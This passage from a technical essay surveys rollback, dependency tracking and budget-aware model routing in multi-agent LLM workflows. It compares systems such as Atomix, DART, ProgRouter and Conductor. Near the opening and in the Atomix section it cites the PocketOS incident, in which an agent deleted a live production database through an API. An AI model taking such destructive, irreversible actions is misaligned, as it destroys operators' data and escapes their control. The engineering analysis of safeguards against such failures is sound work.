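The PocketOS incident shows how easily someone could choose the wrong class. A developer who knew that Railway's website gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion might reasonably have labelled deletion as reversible, but at the time that label was wrong for deletions made through the API. Labels also go out of date, and the correct one here changed when Railway introduced a delay.

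The orchestrator has to be reliable too. When Mohammadi and colleagues made it raise a frontier too early, all 200 trials committed in the wrong order, and when it never raised the frontier, all 200 got stuck. This is another reason to keep the job in ordinary code.

The prototype runs as a single process, so its guarantees don't cover agents spread over several servers. Mohammadi and colleagues simulated 50 crashes at each of four moments and found no duplicated actions. But in all 100 crashes that came before the action ran, the action was lost. A missed payment is better than a duplicate one, provided somebody notices that the supplier hasn't been paid.

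Software at Atomix's level can't guarantee that two irreversible actions in one transaction will both succeed. If a transaction ends with a bank transfer and an email, Atomix releases one after the other, so the transfer may succeed while the email keeps failing. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records what went out and what didn't. To guarantee that both succeed, the bank and the email service would have to let Atomix prepare both actions and confirm them together.

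Finally, Atomix doesn't check whether an action makes sense. In one test, it committed all 22 senseless changes until a developer supplied a rule to reject them, after which it committed none. It probably wouldn't have saved the PocketOS database, because the agent sent its command straight to Railway and Atomix controls only calls that pass through an adapter. Even with an adapter, Atomix would have held the deletion until its turn and then let it through, unless a rule forbade deleting live data.

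### How much to undo

The developer has to decide how much to include in one transaction. If the whole trip is one transaction and no rental car is available, Atomix cancels usable flight and hotel bookings. If each booking is its own transaction, those reservations survive, but an email in a separate transaction may confirm the car before its booking fails. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend grouping the actions of one phase of an agent's work, which is larger than a single call but smaller than a long workflow.

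Mraz and colleagues leave open whether an abort should undo a whole task, a single tool call or the reasoning since some point between calls. They propose recording what each task reads and writes, which they call its footprint. After a failure, the orchestrator would undo only the failed task's changes and the work of tasks that had read them. When the car booking fails, it would discard the email, which mentions the car, and keep the flight and the hotel.

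Mraz and colleagues also ask when an agent should repair a partial result instead of rolling it back. Unlike a database, an LLM can sometimes read a half-finished change and work out how to complete it. Repair saves good work and may avoid cancellation fees. But a repair is one more sampled decision, whereas rollback returns to a state already known to be sound. They would therefore accept a repair only if the result meets stated conditions. For code, a programmer can require that it passes its tests, but for a trip, someone would have to write conditions like those that SagaLLM's validators check.

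Restarting a task can also cause problems, because the LLM may make different choices. On the second attempt at the trip, it could pick another flight and disrupt bookings unrelated to the failure. Mraz and colleagues suggest logging every model output and tool result so that a restarted task can reuse them up to the point of failure.

Existing research offers little help with these choices. *Always-On Agents* found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Those 27 include three abilities: restoring an agent's stored information, compensating for a partly finished workflow, and reversing an effect on the outside world. The last is the hardest and, according to the survey, even rarer than the total suggests. The survey covers a selected set of works rather than the whole field, but within that set the share with any rollback stayed below 10% in every year from 2023 to 2026.

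## Redoing one step while later work stands: DART

Undoing a failed step and everything that used its output, as Mraz and colleagues propose, works as long as the later steps can still withdraw their results. It gets harder once they have committed. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, give the example of an assistant that arranges a meeting. The table adds steps 3 and 4 to their example:

| Step | Result | Depends on | State when the error comes to light |
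|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read three calendars | A list of possible times | Nothing | Finished, but wrong |
| 2. Send invitations | Invitations for Tuesday at 10 | Step 1 | Committed |
| 3. Book a room | A room for Tuesday at 10 | Step 2 | Committed |
| 4. Draft the agenda | The agenda | Nothing | Committed |

The calendar tool used an outdated copy of the calendar, and one participant is busy on Tuesday. Rerunning the whole workflow would redo the agenda unnecessarily and send a second set of invitations. If the orchestrator reruns only step 1, the new list may show Wednesday and Thursday while the invitations and the room are still for Tuesday.

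Freezing the invitations doesn't prevent this, because step 1 can still replace the list they rely on. To protect a frozen result, the orchestrator also has to freeze whatever went into it. Many agent frameworks can restore a saved state of step 1, but they don't check whether the restored workflow still makes sense. DART, which runs alongside an agent, adds that check.

### Four decisions before a rollback

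DART works with agents whose steps follow a state machine. It reacts only to failures that show up at a particular action, such as a timeout, a refused call or a missing input. It then makes four decisions.

DART first finds the failed instance, meaning one run of one kind of step on one item. Suppose a user picks a time for the first slot in a schedule, then reopens the slot and changes it to Friday. These are two instances, and restoring the wrong one would erase the Friday choice. To tell them apart, DART identifies each instance by the kind of step, the item and the run number. If it can't narrow the failure to one instance, it reruns the whole task.

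Next, DART certifies the points from which this instance could safely resume. Developers mark the candidates in advance, and a candidate counts as a recoverable boundary if it passes four tests:

- **Decidable:** it belongs to exactly one instance.
- **Closed:** the instance has completed a handoff there, with no choice left open.
- **Separable:** resuming there reruns only this instance.
- **Controllable:** the developer's rules on side effects allow a rollback past it.

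For example, a route planner's state machine may allow a move from "waiting for the user to choose a place" to "stop ready". The move is legal, but it isn't a recoverable boundary if the user hasn't chosen yet.

DART saves a checkpoint for an instance when it starts, when it commits and sometimes when it exits. By default, a rollback may use only the start and commit checkpoints.

Finally, DART chooses among these checkpoints. Rolling back instance I to checkpoint c is admissible if all five of these conditions hold:

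1. DART has identified I as the failed instance.
2. c is a saved checkpoint of I.
3. The rollback stays within I.
4. No committed later instance has used I's output.
5. The rollback crosses no side effect that the developer's rules protect.

If several checkpoints qualify, DART restores the latest, which saves the most work. To test the fourth condition, it compares what each instance reads and writes. If W(p) is everything that instance p writes and R(q) is everything that instance q reads, then q depends on p when

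W(p) ∩ R(q) ≠ ∅

In the meeting example, step 1 writes the list of times and step 2 reads it, so the sent invitations block a rollback of step 1. Developers supply much of the information about what each step reads and writes, and they deliberately include reads and writes that may not occur. DART may therefore block a harmless rollback. If developers leave out a read or write that does occur, DART may allow a harmful rollback, the same weakness that Atomix has when an adapter lists too few resources.

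### One rollback admitted, one refused

Two of Yang and colleagues' tests involve an agent that fills in a schedule. In the first, the agent settles five slots, submits the schedule, and then fails while displaying the result. The second test includes a request to roll back the first slot after the schedule is final.

| Condition | Display the submitted schedule again | Redo the first slot |
|---|---|---|
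| Failed instance identified | Yes, the final step | Yes, the first slot |
| Saved checkpoint | Yes, from after the submission | Yes, from when the slot committed |
| Stays within the instance | Yes | Yes |
| No committed instance has used the output | Yes | No, the second slot and the final schedule have |
| No protected side effect crossed | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Admit | Refuse |

The first rollback repeats a single action. The second would return the agent to the start of the final step, before the submission. When Yang and colleagues switched off the fourth condition, the software also allowed the second rollback, which invalidated both the second slot and the final schedule.

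### How much work DART saved

Yang and colleagues ran 21 cases in which recovery had to preserve earlier commitments, five times each. They compared DART with a full rerun, with a restore to the start of the failed step, and with a restore to a coarser checkpoint at a fixed stage of the workflow. The table gives the success rate and the median number of actions repeated:

| Task | Full rerun | Start of failed step | Coarser checkpoint | DART |
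|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning (8 cases) | 100%, 18 actions | 0% | 100%, 4 actions | 100%, 1 action |
| Filling in a schedule (7 cases) | 100%, 29 actions | 0% | Not tested | 100%, 1 action |
| Diagnosis and repair (6 cases) | 100%, 16.5 actions | 0% | 100%, 5 actions | 100%, 2 actions |

DART also recovered much faster than a full rerun. On the schedules, for instance, it took 1.1 seconds instead of 34.7. But the failures of ordinary local recovery here came mostly from one method, restoring to the start of the step. The coarser checkpoint succeeded wherever Yang and colleagues tested it, and DART saved only three actions by comparison. In 12 further cases without such commitments, every method succeeded, and DART repeated about as many actions as the simpler local restores.

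They also built a comparison system on LangGraph, an agent framework that saves checkpoints and can resume from them. It recovered in three of four groups of cases, usually faster than DART. In the fourth group, schedules with earlier commitments, it never recovered. DART recovered every time and repeated one action, compared with 25.5 for a full rerun. This is a useful counterexample, but it comes from a small test with at most four cases per type of task. It is also hard to reconcile with another table in the paper, which lists 100% success for the LangGraph system on a set of cases that includes schedules with earlier commitments.

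For a safety audit, Yang and colleagues added two tasks that ran without live LLMs, data processing and travel planning. Across all five tasks, DART's outcome matched that of a full rerun in all 54 cases. In 47 rollback decisions, DART admitted 35 rollbacks and refused 12. None of the 35 was unsafe, and forcing any of the 12 would have caused harm.

Seven of the refusals protected side effects. Only five, one per task, came from the rule about committed later work, so this is a limited test of DART's main idea. None of the 35 admitted rollbacks was found to be unsafe, but even in a random sample that result would be compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 8%. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers chose the cases, placed the failures and wrote the audit rules themselves.

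DART also treats the step where a failure appears as the one to repair. *AgentTether* (2026) analysed 83 failed runs of a banking agent and found that the failure appeared only at the end, well after the step that caused it. The outdated calendar is an error of this type. The tool returned a normal-looking list, so DART would have no failure to respond to until another component reported one.

### After a refusal

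When DART refuses a local rollback, it reruns the whole task. This is unsafe if the task has already had effects outside the system, although Yang and colleagues call it always safe. In the meeting example, DART would refuse to redo step 1 because the invitations have gone out, and the full rerun would then send them again. The audit could have missed a similar mistake in the schedule cases, because it compared only final schedules and earlier work there, not lasting side effects.

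The paper's own theorem suggests a better response. It shows that rolling back a step can guarantee a correct result only if the system also compensates for, invalidates or rolls back any committed later step that used its output. Here the orchestrator would cancel the invitations and the room, redo steps 1 to 3, and keep the agenda. SagaLLM's dependency graph serves the same purpose for bookings. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) notes that software build tools routinely work this way, redoing only what depends on a changed source.

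*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested selective redoing for a related problem, in which a user changes a request while agents are working on it. The software uses recorded dependencies to find the affected work, stops or redoes it, and keeps the rest. Like Atomix with its sealed transactions, it holds back outside effects until a final check. In two applications, it made 41% and 56% fewer model calls than a full restart, and 31% and 44% fewer than redoing everything from the first affected step onwards. Token use fell by only 8% in the application with 41% fewer calls. In all 48 cases without detailed dependency records, the software restarted the whole workflow.

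### Sending a proof back to an earlier step

The steps of a mathematical proof also depend on one another, but nobody outside the system acts on them before the proof is finished, so the system can discard later steps and lose only computation. *STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with three LLM agents and a Python program as orchestrator. The Reasoner writes a plan, typically of six to ten steps, and carries it out. The Verifier checks each step. The Meta-Strategist keeps a memory of all attempts, intervenes when work stalls and is the only agent that can approve a new plan.

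The Verifier returns one of four verdicts: accept the step, challenge it, trace back to step M, or propose a new plan. If it finds at step 6 that step 3 was wrong, the orchestrator archives steps 3 to 6, gives the Reasoner a fresh session and restarts at step 3. The orchestrator also gives the new session intermediate results that the Verifier has already accepted. Wu and colleagues describe no dependency check for these, so a result from step 4 that relied on the error in step 3 might survive.

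The orchestrator reads only labelled fields in the agents' reports, so a remark such as "we could go back to step 2" within an argument has no effect. If a trace-back verdict lacks a usable step number, the orchestrator escalates it. This prevents accidental rollbacks, but the orchestrator still accepts a wrong verdict if it is correctly formatted.

With GPT-5.5 in all three roles, the system solved 94% of Apex 2025, a set of 12 very hard competition problems, while GPT-5.5 alone solved 80%. How often it traced back depended on the difficulty of the contest:

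| Contest | Runs with a trace-back | Trace-backs per run | Average time per problem | Agent calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0 | 8 min | 12 |
| Putnam 2025 | 19% | 1.02 | 16 min | 12 |
| USAMO 2026 | 25% | 0.54 | 17 min | 16 |
| IMO 2025 | 18% | 1.09 | 55 min | 20 |
| Apex 2025 | 36% | 1.39 | 87 min | 24 |

Runs that traced back usually did so several times, averaging about four times on Apex 2025 and six on the IMO. Wu and colleagues don't report the resources used for trace-backs separately. In the most resource-intensive example, a tiling problem, the system took 12 trace-backs, two new plans and more than eight hours to reach the correct answer.

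To measure what each part contributed, they removed parts from a cheaper version that used GPT-5.2. These are the scores in percent:

| Version | AIME 2025 | Apex 2025 | Putnam 2025 | IMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 100 | 14 | 76 | 58 |
| Full system | 100 | 52 | 92 | 75 |
| Without the Meta-Strategist | 100 | 42 | 92 | 33 |
| Without trace-backs or new plans | 92 | 17 | 38 | 18 |

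When the team couldn't go back, it did worse than the model alone on three of the four contests. STRATUS showed a similar pattern without its retries. Dividing the work and adding a verifier can evidently make results worse if the system can't act on what the verifier finds.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, though. Wu and colleagues disabled trace-backs by turning trace-back verdicts into challenges, so a Verifier that had found an error in step 3 could only keep disputing step 6. They also removed trace-backs and new plans together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

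One Apex problem, which asks for the largest constant that makes an inequality true for a whole family of polygons, shows why the difference matters. The Reasoner planned to prove that the answer was 3/4 and got stuck at step 4. Three trace-backs to step 4 failed because the claim was false. The Meta-Strategist then ordered a new plan and ruled out 3/4, and the system found the correct answer, 1/2.

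### Who should decide on a rollback

A step agent has the details of its work in its context and can react to an error before another step uses the result. The orchestrator can see which other steps have used that result. The case for letting step agents decide is therefore strongest if they notice their own errors early.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cast doubt on this. They examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 68 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the final failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. The agent that made the error, or its orchestrator, flagged a problem in 17 runs. A tool or verifier did so in nine, and another agent in three.

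These figures make step agents look worse than they are, because runs in which an agent caught and fixed its mistake would often have succeeded and been left out of the sample. An LLM did the annotation, and no human checked it. Still, noticing a problem rarely helped, because no response fully removed the error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was at fault, and a restored agent would have followed it again, as the Reasoner did with 3/4.

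Agents can manage their own rollbacks well under easier conditions. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a single agent decide when to rewind and how far. On 82 long engineering tasks, the agent's success rate with GPT-5.4 rose from 62% to 88%. But it worked only on files that the software could restore and that no other agents relied on. After each failed submission, it also received feedback from the benchmark on which requirement it had missed.

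In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the working agent can request a rollback and give a reason, a separate reviewer decides whether to grant it, and a selector picks the checkpoint. The reviewer also inspects the work at intervals, more often when it seems to be going badly. On a benchmark of simulated science experiments, combining requests with these variable intervals solved 77% of tasks. Reviewing only at the agent's request solved 73%, and reviewing only on a schedule solved 72% to 75%. The differences are small, and combining requests with reviews at fixed intervals did worst, at 69%. The reviewer made the decision in every version, so the experiment compares ways of triggering a review and doesn't test giving the agent the final say.

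On this evidence, a step agent should be free to redo its own work until another step uses the result or the work has an effect outside the system. After that, it should be able to halt and request a rollback, but the orchestrator should decide whether to roll back. Ordinary code can check whether a committed step has used the result, because that is recorded. Deciding whether the fault lies in the step or in the whole plan takes judgement, preferably from an agent that didn't do the work, and that agent's proposal should still have to pass the code's check. In the meeting example, the calendar agent could reread the calendars freely before the invitations went out. Afterwards it would report the outdated copy, and the orchestrator would either cancel the invitations and the room or ask the organiser what to do.

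## Choosing a model for each step under a budget: ProgRouter

Every rerun adds to a workflow's cost, and the orchestrator usually has to keep the workflow within budget. It can spend less by using a cheap model for easy steps and an expensive one only for hard steps. ProgRouter chooses a model before each call, based on an estimate of how far the job has progressed. But a cheap model that fails often can cost more than an expensive one that succeeds the first time.

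### What a workflow pays for

Providers charge for the tokens a model reads and, at a higher price, for the tokens it writes. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MeterRouter*, write the cost of one call as

C = c_in × T_in + c_out × T_out

where T_in and T_out are the tokens read and written, and c_in and c_out are the model's prices per token. The workflow's bill is the sum over all calls, including those for coordination, checks and reruns. In *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an LLM orchestrator's routing decisions alone took 17% to 25% of the tokens, depending on the task.

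Handoffs raise the cost when each agent receives everything written before. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026) shows that the number of reread tokens then grows with the square of the number of calls. If N calls each produce T tokens, later calls reread T × N(N − 1)/2 tokens in total. For example, if ten calls each write 2,000 tokens, they produce 20,000 tokens and reread 90,000.

Checks can use more tokens than the work they examine. In *Tokenomics*, Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026) traced 30 jobs in ChatDev, a system in which LLM agents play the staff of a small software company. Code review took 59% of the tokens on average, and the initial coding took under 9%. Input made up 54% of all tokens, but it would account for only about 23% of the bill if output cost four times as much as input. For the models in Xu and colleagues' tests, output costs three to four times as much. The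 survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) calls loading context the dominant cost, which is true of tokens but not necessarily of money.

A higher price doesn't guarantee more correct answers either. MiniMax-M3 costs twice as much per token as gpt-oss-120b, but when Xu and colleagues tested each model as a single agent on the same 3,654 questions, MiniMax-M3 answered 53% correctly and gpt-oss-120b answered 62.5% correctly.

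### When a cheap model saves money

This example uses the five-step invoice workflow with invented prices. An expensive model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and a cheap one costs a tenth of that. Each step reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000, so it costs 3 cents with the expensive model and 0.3 cents with the cheap one. Checking a step costs 1 cent. If the expensive model runs all five steps and is always right, processing an invoice costs 5 × (3 + 1) = 20 cents.

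Now the cheap model reads the invoice and writes the report. It gets each step right 90% of the time, and the checker catches every error immediately. Each of these steps takes 1/0.9 attempts on average and costs 1.3/0.9 = 1.44 cents. Processing the invoice costs 14.9 cents in total, a saving of 26%.

Then a supplier starts sending faint scans. The cheap model misreads 40% of them, and the wrong amounts look plausible enough to pass the check. The error shows up only after the matching and rules agents have finished, so each misreading wastes 1.3 + 4 + 4 = 9.3 cents. At a 40% failure rate, an invoice is misread an average of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, times before it is read correctly, which adds 6.2 cents. The total is now 20.9 cents, more than the expensive model would have cost.

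*AgentRouter* (2026) describes the same danger, in which a cheap model's subtly wrong result corrupts the context that the strong model reasons from at the next step. Switching to the expensive model after the first misreading would lower the average cost to 19.5 cents. So the best model for a step can depend on what happened earlier in the run.

### How ProgRouter chooses

A company can also assign models before any run begins. *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (2026) does this for customer support. With a budget of $5 for 1,000 runs, it assigns technical diagnosis and refund calculations to a stronger model and the other steps to a cheaper one. Because the assignments are made in advance, they can't be adjusted when a run turns up a problem such as a faint scan. In *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead choose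 between a cheap and an expensive model at every step. In *PROGROUTER*, Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang (2026) choose among up to nine models.

ProgRouter splits the orchestrator's job between an LLM coordinator and a separate software router. The coordinator keeps a record of the task, picks the role to run next (such as analyst or coder) and revises the plan. The router picks the model for that role. It aims to maximise the average quality of finished tasks within limits on energy per task, time per task and average energy over all tasks.

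Since quality is known only at the end, the router relies on a progress score between 0 and 1:

g = b + αr + βd + γe

Rules first classify the workflow as invalid, recoverable, partly successful or complete, which gives the base score b. The other terms are the share of requirements met (r), the average change over the last few steps (d), and whether the latest step changed anything meaningful (e). The weights α, β and γ depend on the classification.

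Small statistical models then predict ŷ(m), the progress that each candidate model m would add. One works from numbers such as the current score, another from the coordinator's written summary, and a third combines their estimates. The router selects the model with the highest value of

V(1 − g)ŷ(m) − Q(E(m) − Ẽ) − c_E E(m) − c_T T(m)

Here E(m) and T(m) are the energy and time of the call, Ẽ is the target for average energy per task, and V sets how much quality counts. Q is the accumulated excess over that target from earlier tasks. The factor 1 − g gives progress more weight early on, so a predicted gain of 0.1 counts nine times as much at g = 0.1 as at g = 0.9. The penalties c_E and c_T rise as the task approaches its own limits.

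The router learns while it works. It often picks models at random at first, but does so less over time. It records how much the progress score rose and periodically retrains its predictors on these samples. The router learns to raise this score, which is useful only as far as the score tracks real success. Coding tasks come with tests that help the score do so, but developers have to define new milestones for each kind of work.

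When progress stalls, the coordinator can revise the plan or reassign the subtask. The router has no separate rule for stalls. A low progress score keeps the value of further progress high, so the router will pick a stronger model if it predicts a large enough gain. But the energy and time penalties also rise as the workflow runs, so when a workflow stalls late, the router is more likely to pick a model that uses less energy and time, even if the workflow needs a stronger one.

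These penalties are also soft, meaning they discourage overspending but don't prevent it. Each equals e raised to the share of the limit used, so it grows from about 1 at the start to 2.7 at the limit.

### Quality and energy in the tests

Li and colleagues tested ProgRouter on two sets of programming tasks (HumanEval Plus and MBPP), mathematics problems (MATH-500) and questions that require cited sources (ASQA), using 100 to 200 tasks from each set. ProgRouter chose from nine models for coding and seven for each of the other two kinds of task. These models had between 0.5 billion and 35 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). An 80-billion-parameter model coordinated every workflow.

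They compared ProgRouter with CASCADIA, which starts small and moves to larger models when work stalls, and with MasRouter, which chooses before the work begins. The table also shows workflows that used one small or one large model for all workers:

| Benchmark and energy target | ProgRouter | CASCADIA | MasRouter | Small model only | Large model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Plus, 4,800 J | 93.0%, 4,796 J | 84.8%, 4,658 J | 90.9%, 4,483 J | 19.1%, 5,952 J | 97.1%, 5,443 J |
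| MBPP, 4,500 J | 79.4%, 3,376 J | 78.5%, 3,857 J | 67.8%, 3,700 J | 8.0%, 5,571 J | 93.9%, 4,804 J |
| MATH-500, 7,000 J | 84.3%, 6,112 J | 87.8%, 6,875 J | 73.6%, 8,294 J | 43.4%, 8,830 J | 92.2%, 26,276 J |
| ASQA, 19,000 J | 92.1%, 18,373 J | 89.8%, 27,857 J | 89.8%, 16,368 J | 89.2%, 17,028 J | 92.3%, 21,887 J |

The percentages are the share of tasks solved, except for ASQA, where they measure how well the citations support the answer. A fourth method, which favours whichever model has done best so far, scored lower than ProgRouter and used more energy on all four benchmarks.

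ProgRouter met every target and usually did well against the other routers, though some of its leads are too small to be meaningful, such as its lead of less than one percentage point over CASCADIA on MBPP. On MATH-500, CASCADIA solved more problems than ProgRouter but used 12% more energy.

Reruns can cancel the energy saved by using a smaller model. On both coding benchmarks, the smallest model used more energy than the largest because its failures caused many extra steps. A two-billion-parameter model did even worse on MBPP, using three times as much energy as the largest model and solving 64.5% of the tasks.

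The case against using the large model everywhere is weaker. Li and colleagues set the energy targets themselves, and on MBPP a target 7% higher would have allowed the large model, which solved 94% of the tasks against ProgRouter's 79%. Over 100 tasks, the large model used about 0.04 kilowatt-hours more, which costs less than a cent at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Hardware costs more than electricity, but few companies would accept 14 extra failures to save so little. Routing makes more sense on MATH-500, where the largest model used over four times as much energy.

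On HumanEval Plus, removing ProgRouter's predictor lowered the success rate from 93% to 89%. When the workflow instead chose the model with the most predicted progress per unit of cost, it solved only 18% of tasks and used 63% more energy, because it kept picking low-cost models that got stuck. Removing the penalty for past overspending saved 8% of the energy and lowered the success rate by only 0.3 points, so the penalty contributed little in this test.

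### What the energy figures leave out

Li and colleagues count the GPU energy of all LLM calls, including the coordinator's. They leave out CPU energy, which they consider negligible, so their total excludes most of the energy used to run and retrain the router's small predictors.

A more important omission is the warm-up period. The results cover only tasks that came after the router had collected enough samples and mostly stopped choosing models at random. A company would also pay for the earlier tasks, including those that went badly because of a random choice. Over thousands of similar tasks this cost hardly matters, but over a few hundred it could use up much of the saving.

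The experiment also has no monolithic agent, so it can't show whether the steps need separate agents. A single agent could change models between calls too. Xu and colleagues offer a more useful comparison. Their MeterRouter builds a team for each question, choosing each agent's role, model and inputs within a budget in dollars:

| System | Correct answers | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
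| Single agent, gpt-oss-120b, reasoning step by step | 63.0% | $1.84 |
| Fixed chain of agents, gpt-oss-120b | 59.3% | $3.65 |
| MeterRouter, three models | 66.7% | $2.56 |
| MasRouter, three models | 66.8% | $14.15 |

MeterRouter matched MasRouter at 82% lower cost, excluding training. But when Xu and colleagues restricted it to gpt-oss-120b, it scored about 63.5%, only half a point more than the single agent on the same model. This suggests that building a team helped little unless the system could also mix models.

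They attribute most of MeterRouter's gain to how it arranges the agents, because forcing it into a fixed arrangement lowered its score by about seven points. Part of that benefit may come from being free to use fewer agents. On one benchmark of general questions, it averaged only 1.4 agents per question.

### Conductor: a fixed route with hard limits

In May 2026, Microsoft released *Conductor*, a simpler tool for workflows whose structure is known in advance. A developer defines the agents, their models and the routes between them in a text file. For example, an architect agent writes a design and a reviewer checks it. If the reviewer approves, the workflow ends. Otherwise, the design goes back to the architect. Ordinary code follows these routes, so choosing the next agent uses no tokens.

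The developer also picks each agent's model, such as a small one for classification and a large one for complex reasoning. Some steps need no model. For example, a script can run a program's tests and route the workflow based on the result. Unlike ProgRouter, Conductor needs no warm-up, but it won't detect on its own that a step needs a stronger model.

Conductor has three settings for what an agent sees. Applied to the earlier example of ten agents that write 2,000 tokens each, they give:

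| Setting | What each agent sees | Tokens reread |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulate (the default) | All earlier outputs | 90,000 |
| Last only | The previous output | 18,000 |
| Explicit | Named outputs, here two per agent where available | 34,000 |

The cheapest setting can remove information that a later step needs. In the invoice workflow, the reporting agent needs both the approved record and the bank's receipt, so "last only" would leave it without the record. Naming the two outputs costs a little more but gives the agent both.

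Microsoft reports that explicit mode "cuts token consumption significantly" but gives no measurements of this or of the savings from mixing models. The figures in the table are calculated, and actual savings depend on how many outputs each agent needs and how long they are.

Hard limits stop runaway workflows. According to *conductor*, the tool's instructions for coding agents, a developer can cap a run at up to 500 iterations and set time limits. An iteration cap limits spending only loosely, because 500 iterations would cost $20 at 4 cents each but more as contexts grow.

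### Running out of budget before the cleanup

Suppose an agent has booked a flight and a hotel when the rental car turns out to be unavailable. The workflow should cancel both bookings, but it reaches its token limit first. The limit prevents a larger AI bill but leaves the traveller with two unwanted bookings. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) call such a leftover an uncompensated residue in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*.

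This danger is inferred from how budget limits work. ProgRouter and MeterRouter were tested on questions and code, where a stopped run leaves nothing to cancel. Conductor saves a checkpoint when a run fails so that someone can resume it, but that doesn't cancel a booking the run has already made.

Time limits on ordinary workflows already cause this problem. *Cancellation and termination*, part of the manual for Temporal, a platform that runs long workflows, explains that cancellation lets a workflow's code undo its completed steps before it stops, while termination closes the workflow immediately without cleanup. *Recommended way for running cleanup activity on workflow timeout*, a discussion on Temporal's forum, advises against using the platform's workflow timeout because it works like termination on a timer.

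In *Workflow timeout and saga compensation*, another forum discussion, one developer found that cancelling a workflow also stopped its compensation, which had to run separately to avoid the cancellation signal. The discussion also recommends registering each compensation before its action starts, because if the action ran first, a stop between the two steps would leave no registered way to undo it. The compensation must then also work if the action never happened.

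A budget limit should therefore trigger cancellation, and the orchestrator should keep enough money for it. MeterRouter already reserves money for a later call that the team needs in order to produce an answer. The same method could cover compensation. Before each booking, the orchestrator would require

remaining budget ≥ cost of this booking step + cost of cancelling it and all earlier bookings

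If each booking costs 10 cents in model calls and each cancellation costs 4 cents, the agent may try to book the car only if it has at least 10 + 3 × 4 = 22 cents left, enough to make the booking and then cancel the flight, hotel and car. With 15 cents left, it would stop and still have enough to cancel the flight and hotel.

Agents that share a token budget have to reserve money when they check the budget, as in the case of the two invoices that drew on one department's budget. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that such reservations keep total spending within a task's budget despite retries and delegation. The proof covers spending in general and doesn't address whether the reserve is large enough for a cleanup.

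A reserve is enough only if the token use of compensation is predictable. No sensible reserve would cover SagaLLM's runaway compensations on the Thanksgiving problem. Cancellations written in ordinary code use no tokens, so the orchestrator can run them even after the token budget runs out.

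## Single agents against teams across 260 configurations

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much extra work coordination between agents causes and when the benefits outweigh it. The study, first released in December 2025 and since revised, compares one agent with four types of team on six benchmarks. It tests up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on each benchmark, for a total of 260 combinations of benchmark, model and architecture. Every architecture had the same tools and task prompts, so the study comes closer to isolating the effect of dividing the work than a comparison of two whole systems, such as Mozi and Biomni.

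| Architecture | Agents | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One | It reasons and acts in one loop |
| Independent | Three | They work separately, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them |
| Debate ("decentralized") | Three | They read and respond to each other's work over three rounds |
| Orchestrated ("centralized") | An orchestrator and three workers | The orchestrator divides the task, checks the results and starts up to five rounds |
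| Hybrid | An orchestrator and three workers | As above, but the workers also exchange some messages directly |

The orchestrated team has the hub-and-spoke layout described earlier. Its workers are step agents only in a loose sense, because the orchestrator divides each task from scratch and all the workers have the same tools. The study doesn't test narrow permissions, coded policies or rollback.

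### Large gains on one benchmark

The table shows the average share of tasks solved. The changes are relative to the single agent, so a fall from 56.8% to 28.2% counts as roughly −50%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Orchestrated team | Change | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (a junior analyst's questions) | 50 | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | Orchestrated |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 100 | 31.8% | About 32% | +0.2% | Debate, +9.2% |
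| WorkBench (office tasks) | 100 | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% | Debate, +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 20 | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% | Hybrid, −2.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 20 | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% | Independent, +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 100 | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% | Hybrid, −39.1% |

Orchestration clearly helped on only one of the six benchmarks. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but changes ranged from −70% for independent agents on PlanCraft to +80.8% for the orchestrated team on Finance Agent.

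Even on Finance Agent, much of the gain didn't require an orchestrator. The independent agents, which never communicate, improved on the single agent by 57%, reaching about 55% success. That is roughly 70% of the orchestrated team's gain over the single agent, so most of the benefit could come from having three agents look for material instead of one.

The small loss on software bugs may understate how hard it is for agents to code together. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

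### Crafting a wall and analysing a merger

Kim and colleagues examined records of individual runs to explain the difference between Finance Agent and PlanCraft. One PlanCraft task is to make a diorite wall. A single agent needs three turns: it looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The orchestrated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third did anything useful, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can already see the inventory. The agents also used up budget on messages to each other that they could have spent on the task.

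In a finance task about a merger, a single agent searched the news and then the company's official filings. It spent five more turns moving from source to source but still covered too few. In the orchestrated team, one agent looked at news and regulation, another at the filings and a third at the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Anthropic's research system, discussed later, divides work similarly.

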